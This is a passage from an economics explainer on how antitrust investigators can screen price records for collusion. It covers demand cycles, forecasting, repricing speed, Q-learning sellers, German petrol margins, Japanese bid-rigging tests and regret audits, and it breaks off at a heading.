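Rotemberg and Saloner kept the assumption that demand in one period is independent of demand in the next. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) dropped that assumption in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*. In their model, a firm still gains the most from cheating in a boom, but it loses the least from the price war that follows if a slump is coming, because there is little profit left to destroy. They conclude that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, and that at the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

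As an example, with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the cable shops face a known four-season cycle in demand and δ is 0.55 per season. The table shows the most profitable prices the shops can sustain.

| Season | Buyers, compared with the slump | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | Same | $9.00 |
| Recovery | Twice as many | $9.00 |
| Boom | Three times as many | $7.27 |
| Decline | Twice as many | $8.10 |

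The shops have the same number of buyers in the recovery and the decline, but they charge 90 cents less in the decline. A screen that adjusted prices only for the number of buyers would leave this difference unexplained. In this short cycle, the price is lowest in the boom because the temptation to undercut is greatest then and the decline comes next.

In Bagwell and Staiger's model (*Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, 1997), collusive prices tend to rise with demand if fast demand growth usually continues, and to fall as demand rises if that growth usually reverses.

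With this many theories, an investigator could find one to fit almost any price record. Low prices in a slump fit Green and Porter's model of a cartel, and low prices in a boom fit Rotemberg and Saloner's. The investigator should therefore establish what the sellers could see and how demand usually moves before looking at the prices.

### Do better forecasts help a cartel?

Software that predicts demand moves sellers away from Green and Porter's assumptions and towards Rotemberg and Saloner's. Miklós-Thal and Tucker's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024) describes their 2019 model, in which better forecasts can make collusion harder. Colluding sellers can use forecasts to fit their prices to demand, but each seller also learns when undercutting would be most profitable.

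In the cable market, forecasts only harm the cartel, because its best price is $9 on both kinds of day. If neither shop could tell a busy day from an ordinary one, a δ of 0.5 would be enough to sustain $9 every day. So when δ is 0.55, perfect forecasts lower the busy-day price from $9 to $7.61 and each shop's average daily profit from $337.50 to about $289.

That model assumes that sellers see one another's prices. When prices are hidden, a forecast can also help a seller distinguish a fall in demand from a rival's secret price cut. In O'Connor and Wilson (2019), *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, either of two random shocks can reduce demand, and if both occur, nobody buys. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether both shocks occurred or its rival undercut it. If software shows that one of the shocks is absent, a seller with no sales knows that its rival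 undercut it. But software also helps a seller choose when to undercut its rival, so it could make collusion easier or harder to sustain.

Martin and Rasch (2022), in *Collusion by Algorithm*, found that when sellers can't see one another's actions, collusive profits first fall and then rise as demand forecasts improve. Profits fall at first mainly because better forecasts make it more tempting to poach customers, and rise later mainly because sellers start fewer price wars by mistake. A cartel with excellent forecasts would therefore have very few price wars for a screen to detect.

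### Learning algorithms that can see demand

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tested whether Q-learning sellers would price as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost nothing to make. In each round demand was low or high with equal probability, and both sellers saw which it was before choosing one of 11 prices from 0 to 5. A monopolist would have charged 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. Competition would have pushed the price to 0 or 0.5. Ye ran 1,000 sessions at each level of patience.

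Patient sellers (δ = 0.96) most often ignored demand. In 49% of sessions, both charged a single price in every round, 2.66 on average, and earned 81% of the fully collusive profit. In theory, sellers this patient should have charged more in booms.

The flat price depended on the sellers' software storing the last round's prices but not its demand. When Ye had the software store both, prices were higher in booms, as the theory predicts, in 57% of sessions.

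Among less patient sellers, with a δ of 0.76, the most common pattern was to charge less in booms. In the 49% of sessions with this pattern, the price averaged 2.11 when demand was low and 1.05 when it was high. Ye sees this as support for Rotemberg and Saloner, but the results fit their theory only loosely. By Ye's calculation, the theory predicts lower prices in booms only when δ is below 0.583. When Ye forced one of these sellers to undercut, the undercut was profitable about 55% of the time, so the threat of punishment does not explain why prices stayed up.

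Patient sellers punished undercutting. When one seller undercut by the smallest possible step, it profited in only 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when demand was high. Both prices stayed low for several rounds and then jumped back up, which looks more like a Green-Porter price war than the gradual recovery that Calvano and colleagues saw. But these wars occurred only because Ye forced a seller to cheat, so the ordinary price record would contain none.

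Ye also ran sessions in which only one seller could see demand. Patient pairs kept a flat price and earned 4% less than when both sellers could see demand, while less patient pairs earned 43% less. Ye argues that the seller without demand data mistook the other's price cuts during booms for cheating and retaliated. Once the sellers had finished learning, however, their prices were low whether demand was high or low, with no recurring price wars.

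The table shows how two screens would treat the most common outcomes. The price in the last row is an estimate based on the sellers' profits.

| Sellers | Price when demand is low | Price when demand is high | Variance screen | Price-war screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, both see demand | 2.66 | 2.66 | Flags them | Finds nothing |
| Less patient, both see demand | 2.11 | 1.05 | Clears them | May take booms for wars |
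| Less patient, one sees demand | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Flags them | Finds nothing |

The variance screen flags both the collusive pair in the first row and the nearly competitive pair in the last. It does not flag the middle pair, whose prices have a coefficient of variation of at least 0.33, more than three times that of frozen perch prices after the perch cartel collapsed. A price-war screen would find many short price drops in the middle pair's prices, because booms last two rounds on average. Demand data would show that these drops are not Green-Porter price wars, which follow weak demand, because they happen when demand is strong.

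### The same prices with and without a cartel

Changes in cost can mislead a screen in the same way. Suppose two competing cable shops each charge about $1 more than their unit cost. Both buy from the same supplier, which cuts its price by $2 in week 4 and raises it again in week 7.

| Week | Unit cost | Shop A's price | Shop B's price | Shop A's margin | Shop B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
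| 1 | $8.00 | $9.05 | $9.05 | $1.05 | $1.05 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $8.95 | $9.05 | $0.95 | $1.05 |
| 3 | $8.00 | $9.05 | $8.95 | $1.05 | $0.95 |
| 4 | $6.00 | $6.95 | $6.95 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| 5 | $6.00 | $7.05 | $7.05 | $1.05 | $1.05 |
| 6 | $6.00 | $6.95 | $7.05 | $0.95 | $1.05 |
| 7 | $8.00 | $9.05 | $8.95 | $1.05 | $0.95 |
| 8 | $8.00 | $8.95 | $8.95 | $0.95 | $0.95 |

A screen that uses only prices would wrongly flag these two shops as a cartel. Both prices drop by about $2 in the same week, stay low for three weeks and jump back together, with a correlation of 0.998. The investigator can remove the false flag by controlling for unit cost. After subtracting it from each price, each shop's margin stays within five cents of $1, and the correlation between the two margins is zero.

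Now suppose two other shops charge exactly the same prices, but their unit cost is $6 throughout. Their margins fall from about $3 to $1 and then return to $3, with no change in cost to explain it. These shops may well be fighting a price war.

Sales figures would not separate the two cases. If buyers take 150 cables a day at $9 and 250 at $7, both pairs of shops sell more in weeks 4 to 6 because their prices are lower. An investigator who mistook those extra sales for a change in demand, and used them to explain the low prices, would clear the cartel too.

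A good control variable affects costs or demand but cannot be influenced by the sellers, like the ice on the Great Lakes. For the cables, an outsider who does not know the shops' costs might use the price of copper, and holiday dates could account for seasonal demand.

An investigator should not simply control for every common cause of correlated prices, because some of these causes can harm consumers. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) shows that sellers with similar algorithms can end up with correlated prices without communicating, and that more correlation leaves consumers worse off. As buyers become more sensitive to price, sellers have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. An investigator who treated the shared software as an innocent explanation would miss the harm to consumers.

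### When prices change demand

On a marketplace, demand often depends on how the platform or a buyer's software ranks the offers, and the ranking may depend on prices. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI shopping agents responded to price, ratings, position on the page and the platform's endorsements, with large differences between models. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that recommends two of three products to each shopper. A seller's price then affects both whether a shopper sees the product and whether they buy it.

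Suppose a shop cuts its price by ten cents and pushes a rival off such a shortlist. The rival loses most of its sales overnight, far more than it would normally lose to a ten-cent cut. If the rival's software treats this as a collapse in demand and cuts its own price, the log will show demand falling and then price. Under Green and Porter's model, this would look like a price war set off by weak demand, when the real cause was the first shop's price cut and its effect on the shortlist.

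An update to the buyers' software can affect every seller at once. If a popular shopping agent starts to give more weight to price, competing shops may all cut their prices that week. An investigator would control for the date of the update, and could also check whether prices fell for similar products that buyers don't choose through the agent.

In Guo and colleagues' model, the arrival of an AI assistant can raise the prices of both products a platform hosts, even though the sellers are competing. The assistant may show a mid-quality product to bargain hunters as well as to shoppers who would pay more. To win the bargain hunters, the seller would have to cut its price for everyone, so it may prefer to give them up. A screen for structural breaks would show prices rising when the assistant was launched, and an investigator who did not know about the launch might suspect a cartel.

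## What changes when sellers react in seconds?

Repricing software can respond to a competitor's price change almost immediately. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a product that reacts to competitors "in 90 seconds" for $249 a month, or hourly for $79.

Fast replies help colluding sellers who can see one another's prices. But when sellers have to infer a rival's price from a noisy signal, speed can make collusion impossible, because a fast reply is based on very little information.

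### When everyone can see a price cut

A cable shop that undercuts the collusive $9 price earns an extra $225 a day until the other shop reacts. If the other shop reacts after an hour, the extra profit is $9.38, and if it reacts after 90 seconds, the extra profit is 23 cents. Buyers order a cable only about once every ten minutes, so most 90-second cuts would win no sales.

The punishment can be short too, because a return to the competitive price for a little over 90 seconds costs the cheating seller more than 23 cents.

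*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) cites an experiment by Friedman and Oprea that supports this reasoning. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by cheating but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. The players could see each other's choices. The median rate of cooperation was 90% when they could change their choices almost continuously and close to zero when they could change them only once.

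### When sellers have to guess

If the shops compete through private coupons instead, each sees only its own orders. A shop that gets half the business at $9 receives an order about every 19 minutes, so if 90 seconds pass without one, it has learned almost nothing about its rival. Faster software doesn't help it learn sooner, because customers still arrive at the same rate.

A seller that reacts within an hour has less information about cheating than one that waits a week. In an invented example, a rival's secret cheating shifts a seller's weekly signal, such as its total sales, by two standard deviations, and the noise is normally distributed and independent from hour to hour. A week has 168 hours, so the shift in one hour is 168 times smaller. The noise's standard deviation is only about 13 times smaller (the square root of 168), so cheating shifts the hourly signal by just 0.15 standard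 deviations.

If the seller accepts a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each test, a weekly test detects the cheating about 52% of the time. An hourly test detects it only 3.5% of the time, which is barely above the false-alarm rate.

The hourly seller has one advantage, which is that a much weaker threat will deter cheating, because an hour of cheating earns only 1/168 as much as a week of it. With the weekly test, cheating raises the probability of a price war by 49 percentage points. An hourly test has to raise it by only 0.29 points to deter cheating equally well.

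Even to achieve that, the seller must accept a false alarm in about 0.54% of hours. Over a week in which nobody cheats, this adds up to a 60% chance of starting a price war, compared with 2.5% under the weekly test.

### A proof that fast sellers cannot collude

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved that this problem can eliminate collusion. In their two-firm model, which resembles Green and Porter's, the most the firms can earn falls to the competitive level as the time between their decisions shrinks towards zero.

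The proof needs three conditions. Noisy information must arrive continuously, without sudden events. The firms must be able to respond to it quickly. And the information must depend only on their total output, so that it can't show which firm cheated.

In one numerical example, the interest rate is 10% a year and full collusion would raise profits 12.5% above the competitive level. If the firms change their output 100 times a year, collusion can raise profits by at most 1.5%.

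The firms cannot avoid the problem by agreeing to hold their output fixed for a week and judging the average price at the end, because each would adjust its output during the week. If the price is high on Monday, each firm knows that a price war has become unlikely and produces more for the rest of the week. If the price is low, each cuts its output to avoid a war and expects the other to do the same. A firm that overproduces on Monday therefore keeps all of the extra profit but bears only part of the cost of the later cuts, so both firms overproduce.

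Payments between the firms don't generally help either. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, a seller with high sales pays one with low sales, but here nobody knows who sold what. If one firm receives money whenever the price is low, it has a reason to push the price down.

The lysine cartel seems to have run into this difficulty. It first tried to maintain a target price. When the price fell, the other members blamed Archer Daniels Midland, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then relied on its monthly sales reports. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that two of the conditions for their proof then no longer held, because the reports arrived slowly and showed who had cheated.

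An outside investigator has an advantage over the firms because the investigator doesn't have to deter cheating and can average a year of prices. The firms would have to deter cheating in each short period using only what they learned in that period. In one version of the model, this prevents them from sustaining collusion, even though anyone can tell from the price whether they are colluding.

The result does not apply to shops that can see each other's posted prices. It also assumes that firms will take any profitable chance to cheat, so it doesn't rule out high prices among algorithms that never learn that undercutting is profitable.

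Sales in a shop also arrive one at a time rather than continuously, and how this affects collusion depends on what each event reveals. If a customer forwards a rival's secret offer, that is a sudden sign of cheating, and sellers who receive such signs can sustain limited collusion however fast they move. An ordinary order is a sign that the rival has probably not cheated, and only a lack of orders is suspicious. In models where sellers receive only this second kind of sign, collusion fails when they move quickly. Those models are only loosely comparable to shops because they assume that both sellers see the same events.

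### How slow information helps a cartel

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) had already separated three changes that economists tend to treat as one: sellers may discount future profits less, change their actions more often, or receive information sooner. If sellers can see one another's actions perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If they see only noisy signals and the interest rate is low, discounting future profits less still helps them cooperate, but acting more often or receiving information sooner makes cooperation harder.

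Delaying the information can therefore restore collusion. In an example from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, firms learn prices a week late. They collude in the first week and compete in the second, while they wait for the first week's prices. At the end of the second week, they use the first week's average price to decide whether to start a price war. Since no news arrives while they are colluding, neither firm can adjust its output in response. They collude only half the time, but they earn more than they could with instant information.

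A survey that an independent agency publishes at fixed intervals can serve the same purpose if firms base their price wars on it and ignore the live price. By this reasoning, a marketplace that gave sellers weekly sales figures instead of a live dashboard could make collusion easier, at least where prices are hidden.

A cartel whose members could observe each other's technology would choose a moderate speed. But if each member could choose its speed secretly, all would choose the fastest so they could react to news before the others, and collusion would become impossible. A seller who secretly pays for 90-second repricing may be undermining a cartel in this way if the cartel depends on noisy signals.

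### A test with students

Bigoni and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of students, who each chose to produce three or four units of a product. Each earned 2 points on average if both produced three units and nothing if both produced four. If only one produced four, that student earned 4 points and the other lost 1. Each student saw only the price, which included a random shock large enough to hide the other's choice.

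The students could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that, in theory, collusion could last only with two-period intervals. With one-period intervals the price is too noisy a guide, and with three-period intervals the gain from cheating is too large. Each student played seven games, with a different partner each time. In half the sessions, partners could chat for two minutes before each game.

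| Periods between decisions | Can collusion last in theory? | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Average length of initial cooperation, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| Two | Yes | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| Three | No | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without chat, the students rarely cooperated, and speed made no clear difference. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a 2012 draft by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo with fewer sessions, reported that the predicted pattern emerged as students gained experience, but that result did not hold up in the final version.

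When pairs could chat, the two-period pairs cooperated most, but by chance their games also lasted longer. After adjusting for game length, Bigoni and colleagues estimated that two-period pairs cooperated about 11 percentage points more than one-period pairs and 13 points more than three-period pairs. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one- and two-period pairs did not differ significantly in how long they initially cooperated.

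Chat mattered far more than speed. It nearly tripled cooperation overall, and pairs who could chat cooperated about two-thirds of the time even where, in theory, collusion could not last. One-period pairs discussed waiting for more evidence before punishing a low price in 18.5% of chats, compared with 9.5% for two-period pairs and 4.8% for three-period pairs. One student wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me".

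Language-model sellers with a private channel could make the same kind of promise. If they behaved like these students, the channel would help them collude more than the speed of their software would hinder them. The experiment is only a rough guide, because its fastest players changed their output every period of a short game, not every few seconds for months.

### Higher prices because one seller is faster

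Speed can also raise prices when sellers are competing. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. The retailers differed greatly in how often they could change prices, and the slower ones charged more for the same products.

| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price compared with retailer A |
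|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
| B | At any hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

A small example, not from the paper, shows why unequal speed could have this effect. Two shops sell slightly different cables that cost them $6 each. At equal prices, each shop sells 100 a day, and for every cent of difference in price, one customer a day switches to the cheaper shop. If both shops set their prices at the same moment, the competitive price is $7 and each makes a profit of $100 a day.

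Now suppose one shop reprices instantly while the other sets its price once a week. The fast shop's most profitable reply is always halfway between $7 and the slow shop's price. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price by a dollar, the fast shop will cut its own by 50 cents, so the cut wins fewer customers than it would if the fast shop's price stayed the same. The slow shop's best choice is $7.50, and the fast shop then charges $7.25.

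The slow shop now sells 75 cables and earns $112.50. The fast shop sells 125 and earns $156.25. Both prices are above the level in the simultaneous game, but the fast shop is only making its best reply, and the slow shop expects it to. Neither shop punishes the other or gives up profit today to protect profit tomorrow. A test based only on supracompetitive prices would still flag both for collusion.

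Brown and MacKay estimated that unequal technology raised the five retailers' prices by an average of 5% and their profits by 10%. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, because nobody has observed the same retailers with equal technology. The price gaps in the table could have other causes, such as differences in costs or in the customers each retailer attracts.

The retailers also reacted much more slowly than the software's advertised speed suggests. When retailer D changed a product's price, retailer A made about 0.8 more changes than usual to its own price for that product over the next three days, an increase of 13%. The two fast retailers' responses built up over 48 to 72 hours, perhaps because the retailers needed time to collect and process rivals' prices.

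According to the model, each firm does best by being either faster or slower than its rival, so the difference in speed can last. The model also suggests that fast pricing could make collusion less likely, because a return to competition is a milder punishment if sellers earn more when they compete.

### Did software raise petrol prices in Germany?

German petrol stations are closer to the case where sellers can see every price cut, because a disclosure policy makes their prices public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from the prices.

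Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they found the week of the largest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other.

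About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading, which supports the method. But a station that began changing its prices more often for some other reason would probably also respond to competitors faster, so two of the four signs are not independent evidence.

Stations that adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters might help pay for the software regardless of conditions at any one station.

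Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and in those markets the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (The 28% figure cited by Bichler and colleagues matches the one in Assad's 2020 working paper, which covered markets with two stations.)

This is the strongest field evidence that widespread pricing software weakens competition, but it does not establish that the stations colluded. Stations with the software began matching price cuts faster, which is consistent with collusion. However, Brown and MacKay note that stations could also reach high prices if each had simply committed to an automatic reply. The researchers also could not tell whether high margins required stations to use the same software, because they could not observe which products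 the stations used.

### Price cycles made by simple rules

Online sellers often use simpler tools than the petrol stations did. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, cite a 2017 European Commission report which found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. They also cite research showing that rule-based repricers are far more common in online retail than software that learns.

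Such rules can move prices sharply without any change in costs or demand. Brown and MacKay describe two sellers of the same book on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. At that rate, a price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to get that high.

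Other rules produce price cycles. Suppose two shops undercut each other one cent at a time from $9 to $7, then jump back to $9. This 200-step cycle lasts five hours if each step takes 90 seconds, and more than eight days if each step takes an hour.

An investigator could mistake the low part of this cycle for a price war, although the price falls gradually, as it did at the Toronto petrol stations. Harrington (2024) also describes such cycles in petrol prices. These cycles existed before learning algorithms, so a cycle is weak evidence about what kind of software the sellers use.

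Price cycles can also occur without either seller making a mistake. Hillenbrand and colleagues analysed a market in which two sellers each choose a pricing rule and cannot change it for 50 periods. Among 67,068 distinct rules, they found some pairs that produced cycles even though neither seller could earn more by switching rules. Other pairs kept the price steady at the competitive level or at any level above it.

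They then let people choose the rules in a laboratory. Most of the design features they copied from commercial repricers raised prices. For example, people who saw warnings about price wars tended to start at a higher price and choose less aggressive rules. Prices were highest when the software offered a ready-made rule that copied the competitor's behaviour. When language models chose the rules, those that reason before answering often picked this kind of rule and reached higher prices than people did. Simpler models more often undercut the competitor.

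Evidence from Amazon is less direct. In 2016, Chen and co-authors examined how third-party sellers used competitors' prices to set their own. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite more recent work by Musolff as arguing that the design of repricers could help sellers reach more collusive prices. A company that sells a repricer may have reason to encourage such prices, because clients that avoid price wars earn more and are more likely to keep subscribing.

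### What a daily price record misses

The hypothetical Green-Porter industry colluded for 40 weeks on average and then fought a ten-week price war. If those weeks were minutes, about 29 cycles would fit into a single day, and every day would contain about the same mixture of collusion and price war. If the price were $150 during collusion and $100 during a price war, the daily average would stay close to $140.

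Even if the collusive spells vary randomly in length, the standard deviation of the daily average price is only about $1.50, compared with about $21 for the minute-to-minute price. A variance screen that used daily averages would calculate a coefficient of variation of about 0.01 and flag the market for unusually stable prices. The flag would be correct, but for the wrong reason, because averaging also removes minute-to-minute noise from prices in a competitive market.

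Recording a single price each day would instead make the price wars look like one-day sales, because one recorded price in five would come from a war, and the prices on the days before and after would usually be normal.

Hourly checks can mislead too. If the cycle lasts exactly 50 minutes, each check comes ten minutes later in the cycle than the one before. The investigator then sees a low price every fifth hour and concludes that wars are about five hours apart. The investigator has to check at least every ten minutes to catch every war, and more often to see whether an unusually low price came just before each one, as the Green-Porter model requires.

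A brief price cut is even easier to miss. Suppose a shop lowers its $9 price by 20% for 30 minutes. Its average price for the day falls by 0.4%, or about four cents. If a rival's software reacts within 90 seconds, an hourly record would usually show both shops changing their prices in the same interval. An investigator could easily mistake this for two competitors passing on the same change in costs.

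Frequent collection is also hard to keep up. Brown and MacKay tried to record every price once an hour, but because of errors and changes to the websites, they recorded prices for about 20 of the 24 hours on an average day.

A researcher with only a few hundred prices can avoid the false five-hour pattern by collecting them at random times. In the Green-Porter market, the prices would form two groups, one near $150 and one near $100. In the market where shops undercut each other by a cent, they would be spread evenly between $7 and $9. But prices collected this way would not show which seller changed its price first or how long the other took to respond.

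## What can the full marketplace log show that prices alone cannot?

A marketplace log shows which seller changed its price first and how much each seller sold at each price. An investigator can use it to check how sellers respond to a rival's price cut and whether they are passing up easy profits. Some stronger tests also need things the log leaves out, such as a seller's costs or access to its software.

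| Test | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Response to a rival's cut | Every seller's time-stamped prices, and ideally the power to cut some prices at random |
| Missed profitable bids | All the bids in many auctions |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices and sales, the odds with which its software chose each price, and a range for its costs |
| Policy queries | Access to a fixed copy of each seller's pricing software |
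| Pairwise test | Both sellers' prices, and the costs and demand conditions that affect them |

### How does a seller respond to a rival's cut?

If shop B cuts its price an hour after shop A does, shop B may be retaliating, or both shops may be passing on the same fall in costs. To tell which, a platform could pay for a coupon on shop A's cable on randomly chosen days and compare shop B's prices on those days with its prices on other days. Costs and demand would be the same on average on both kinds of day, so any difference would be a response to the coupon.

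Competing sellers respond to price cuts too, so the size and length of the response matter. The two shops with slightly different cables have a unit cost of $6 and a competitive price of $7. If they compete and a coupon takes 50 cents off shop A's price, shop B's most profitable reply is to cut its own price by 25 cents, then return to $7 when the coupon ends.

Suppose the shops collude at $9, and shop B punishes any cut by charging $7 for several days. If shop A offers a $1 coupon on its cable, shop B cuts its price by $2. After the coupon ends, shop A charges $9 again, but shop B stays at $7, sells 200 cables and earns $200 a day. It could earn $400 by charging $8. A seller that gives up this much profit is either punishing its rival or making a mistake.

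Learning algorithms can make mistakes. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment, Q-learning sellers usually cut their prices after a rival raised its price, as well as after a rival cut it. The platform should therefore also test how sellers respond to price rises, for example by withdrawing a discount it had been funding. A seller that is punishing undercutting should have no reason to respond to a rise with a price war.

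Small responses take many days of data to detect. If shop B's daily price has a standard deviation of 50 cents, the platform needs about 32 coupon days and 32 ordinary days before a 25-cent response is two standard errors from zero. A two-dollar response would be clear after a few days of each kind.

This experiment is hypothetical. The platform would have to pay for the coupons, and the experiment might set off price wars among real businesses. The test would also miss sellers that never punish anyone, such as the UCB algorithms. The evidence from real shops is weaker because nobody randomised the cuts. Brown and MacKay's fast retailer responded to a slower rival's price changes, but retailers that aren't colluding could do the same.

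### Would a different bid have earned more?

A competing firm should not repeatedly miss an easy way to earn more. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test for auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid wins.

Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of b, and let c be its cost. If b is the firm's best bid, then no higher bid b′ can earn more on average:

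(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′)

A higher bid never wins more often, and the cost can't be negative, so it follows that

b × D(b) ≥ b′ × D(b′)

This means that raising the bid by 1% must lower the chance of winning by at least about 1%, for example from 25% to 24.75%. The investigator can check this without knowing the firm's costs.

Public works auctions in Japan looked suspicious on this test. In the June 2021 version of their paper, Chassang and colleagues examined about 7,100 auctions held by municipalities and 78,000 held by the national government. They measured how far each bid was from the best rival bid and found surprisingly few that were very close. Winners usually won by a clear margin, so they could often have bid slightly more and still won.

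The losing firms were also passing up profit. In the city of Tsuchiura, a firm that cut its bids by 2% would have raised its chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a firm bidding 100, that cut would have raised its expected profit whenever the job cost it less than about 97.

The two checks work better together. High costs could explain why a firm did not bid lower, but they make it harder to explain why it did not bid higher. In Tsuchiura, the check on higher bids by itself implied that at most 87% of bids were competitive. Adding the check on lower bids and assuming that firms marked up their costs by at least 2.5% reduced that limit to 40%.

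The test can also identify individual firms. Among the 30 firms that bid most often in the national auctions, 24 had some bids that competition could not explain. For one firm that entered 2,547 auctions, at most 71% of its bids were competitive.

Other evidence suggests the test is detecting collusion. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three of them, the shortage of near misses disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

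The test assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs on the next, and that firms judge their chances correctly on average. A firm that consistently misjudged its rivals could fail the test without colluding. The investigator must also select bids for study based only on what the firm knew when it bid. If the investigator studied only the auctions a firm won, its chance of winning would appear to be 100%.

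Firms may learn to pass a test for collusion while still colluding. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed a random group of Japanese firms evidence of the firms' own bid rigging. Afterwards, the firms' bids passed a test for collusion, but the researchers found signs that the firms were still colluding. Chassang and colleagues argue that a cartel that adapts to their test is still worse off than it would be without the test, because passing limits how it can collude. Even if they are right, an authority should not treat a pass as proof that a cartel has ended.

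### Auditing one seller's record

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, apply similar reasoning to sellers that post prices. They measure a seller's "calibrated regret". For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most if the seller had made the same switch every time. The regret is the average profit the seller missed by not making these switches:

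regret = Σₚ max_q (average gain from charging q whenever the seller charged p)

The calculation keeps the rivals' prices as they were. If both cable shops charge $9, each earns $300 a day but could earn $400 by charging $8 while the other stays at $9, so each has a regret of $100 a day. If both charge $7, neither could earn more by charging a different price, so the regret is zero. A seller that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation fails the audit, since the calculation leaves out retaliation.

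A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass this audit. In their example, one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more than this mixture, but whenever the seller charged 0.66, it would have earned more at 0.60. Calibrated regret detects this because it is calculated separately for each price.

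The auditor's main problem is that the log shows what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the software to set its prices partly at random and to record the probability of each price. Suppose it charges $8 in a random 5% of hours and sells two cables in one of them. The auditor counts that hour as 40 cables (2 ÷ 0.05) and counts the hours at other prices as zero. Over a long record, the average of these figures gives the right hourly sales at $8, but the individual figures are very noisy.

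The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable audit is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of error, p_max is the highest price, r is the regret the auditor will tolerate, and π is the lowest probability with which the software uses any price. Suppose there are ten prices, the software uses each at least 1% of the time, the accepted chance of error is 5%, and the auditor tolerates a regret of 5% of the highest price. The formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. At one round a second, that would take more than 200 years.

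The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far less data. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) acknowledges the requirement is large and suggests the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. The paper's version drops the rule that the software must try every price. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes whatever sales figures would maximize the seller's regret. A seller that has barely experimented with its prices will therefore tend to fail, whether or not it colludes.

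The auditor also needs a good estimate of the seller's costs. If a cable cost each shop $8, then $9 would be the best reply to a rival's $9, so two colluding shops would pass if the auditor thought the cost might be that high. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, while the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was about 0.012. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail at its true cost but pass if the auditor allowed for the higher one.

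The audit treats some competing sellers as colluders. In the example with one fast shop and one slow shop, the slow shop charged $7.50 because it knew the fast shop would partly match any cut, and it earned $112.50 a day. If the fast shop's price had stayed at $7.25, the slow shop could have earned about $126.56 a day by charging $7.13, so its regret is about $14 a day. Brown and MacKay would call this competition, but Hartline and colleagues count any strategy that relies on rivals' reactions as collusion.

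Sellers that price badly without colluding can fail too. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable, since good pricing algorithms are readily available and a business has little reason to use a bad one. That may be harder to accept when the seller is a small shop whose repricer follows a few fixed rules.

### Asking the software what it would do

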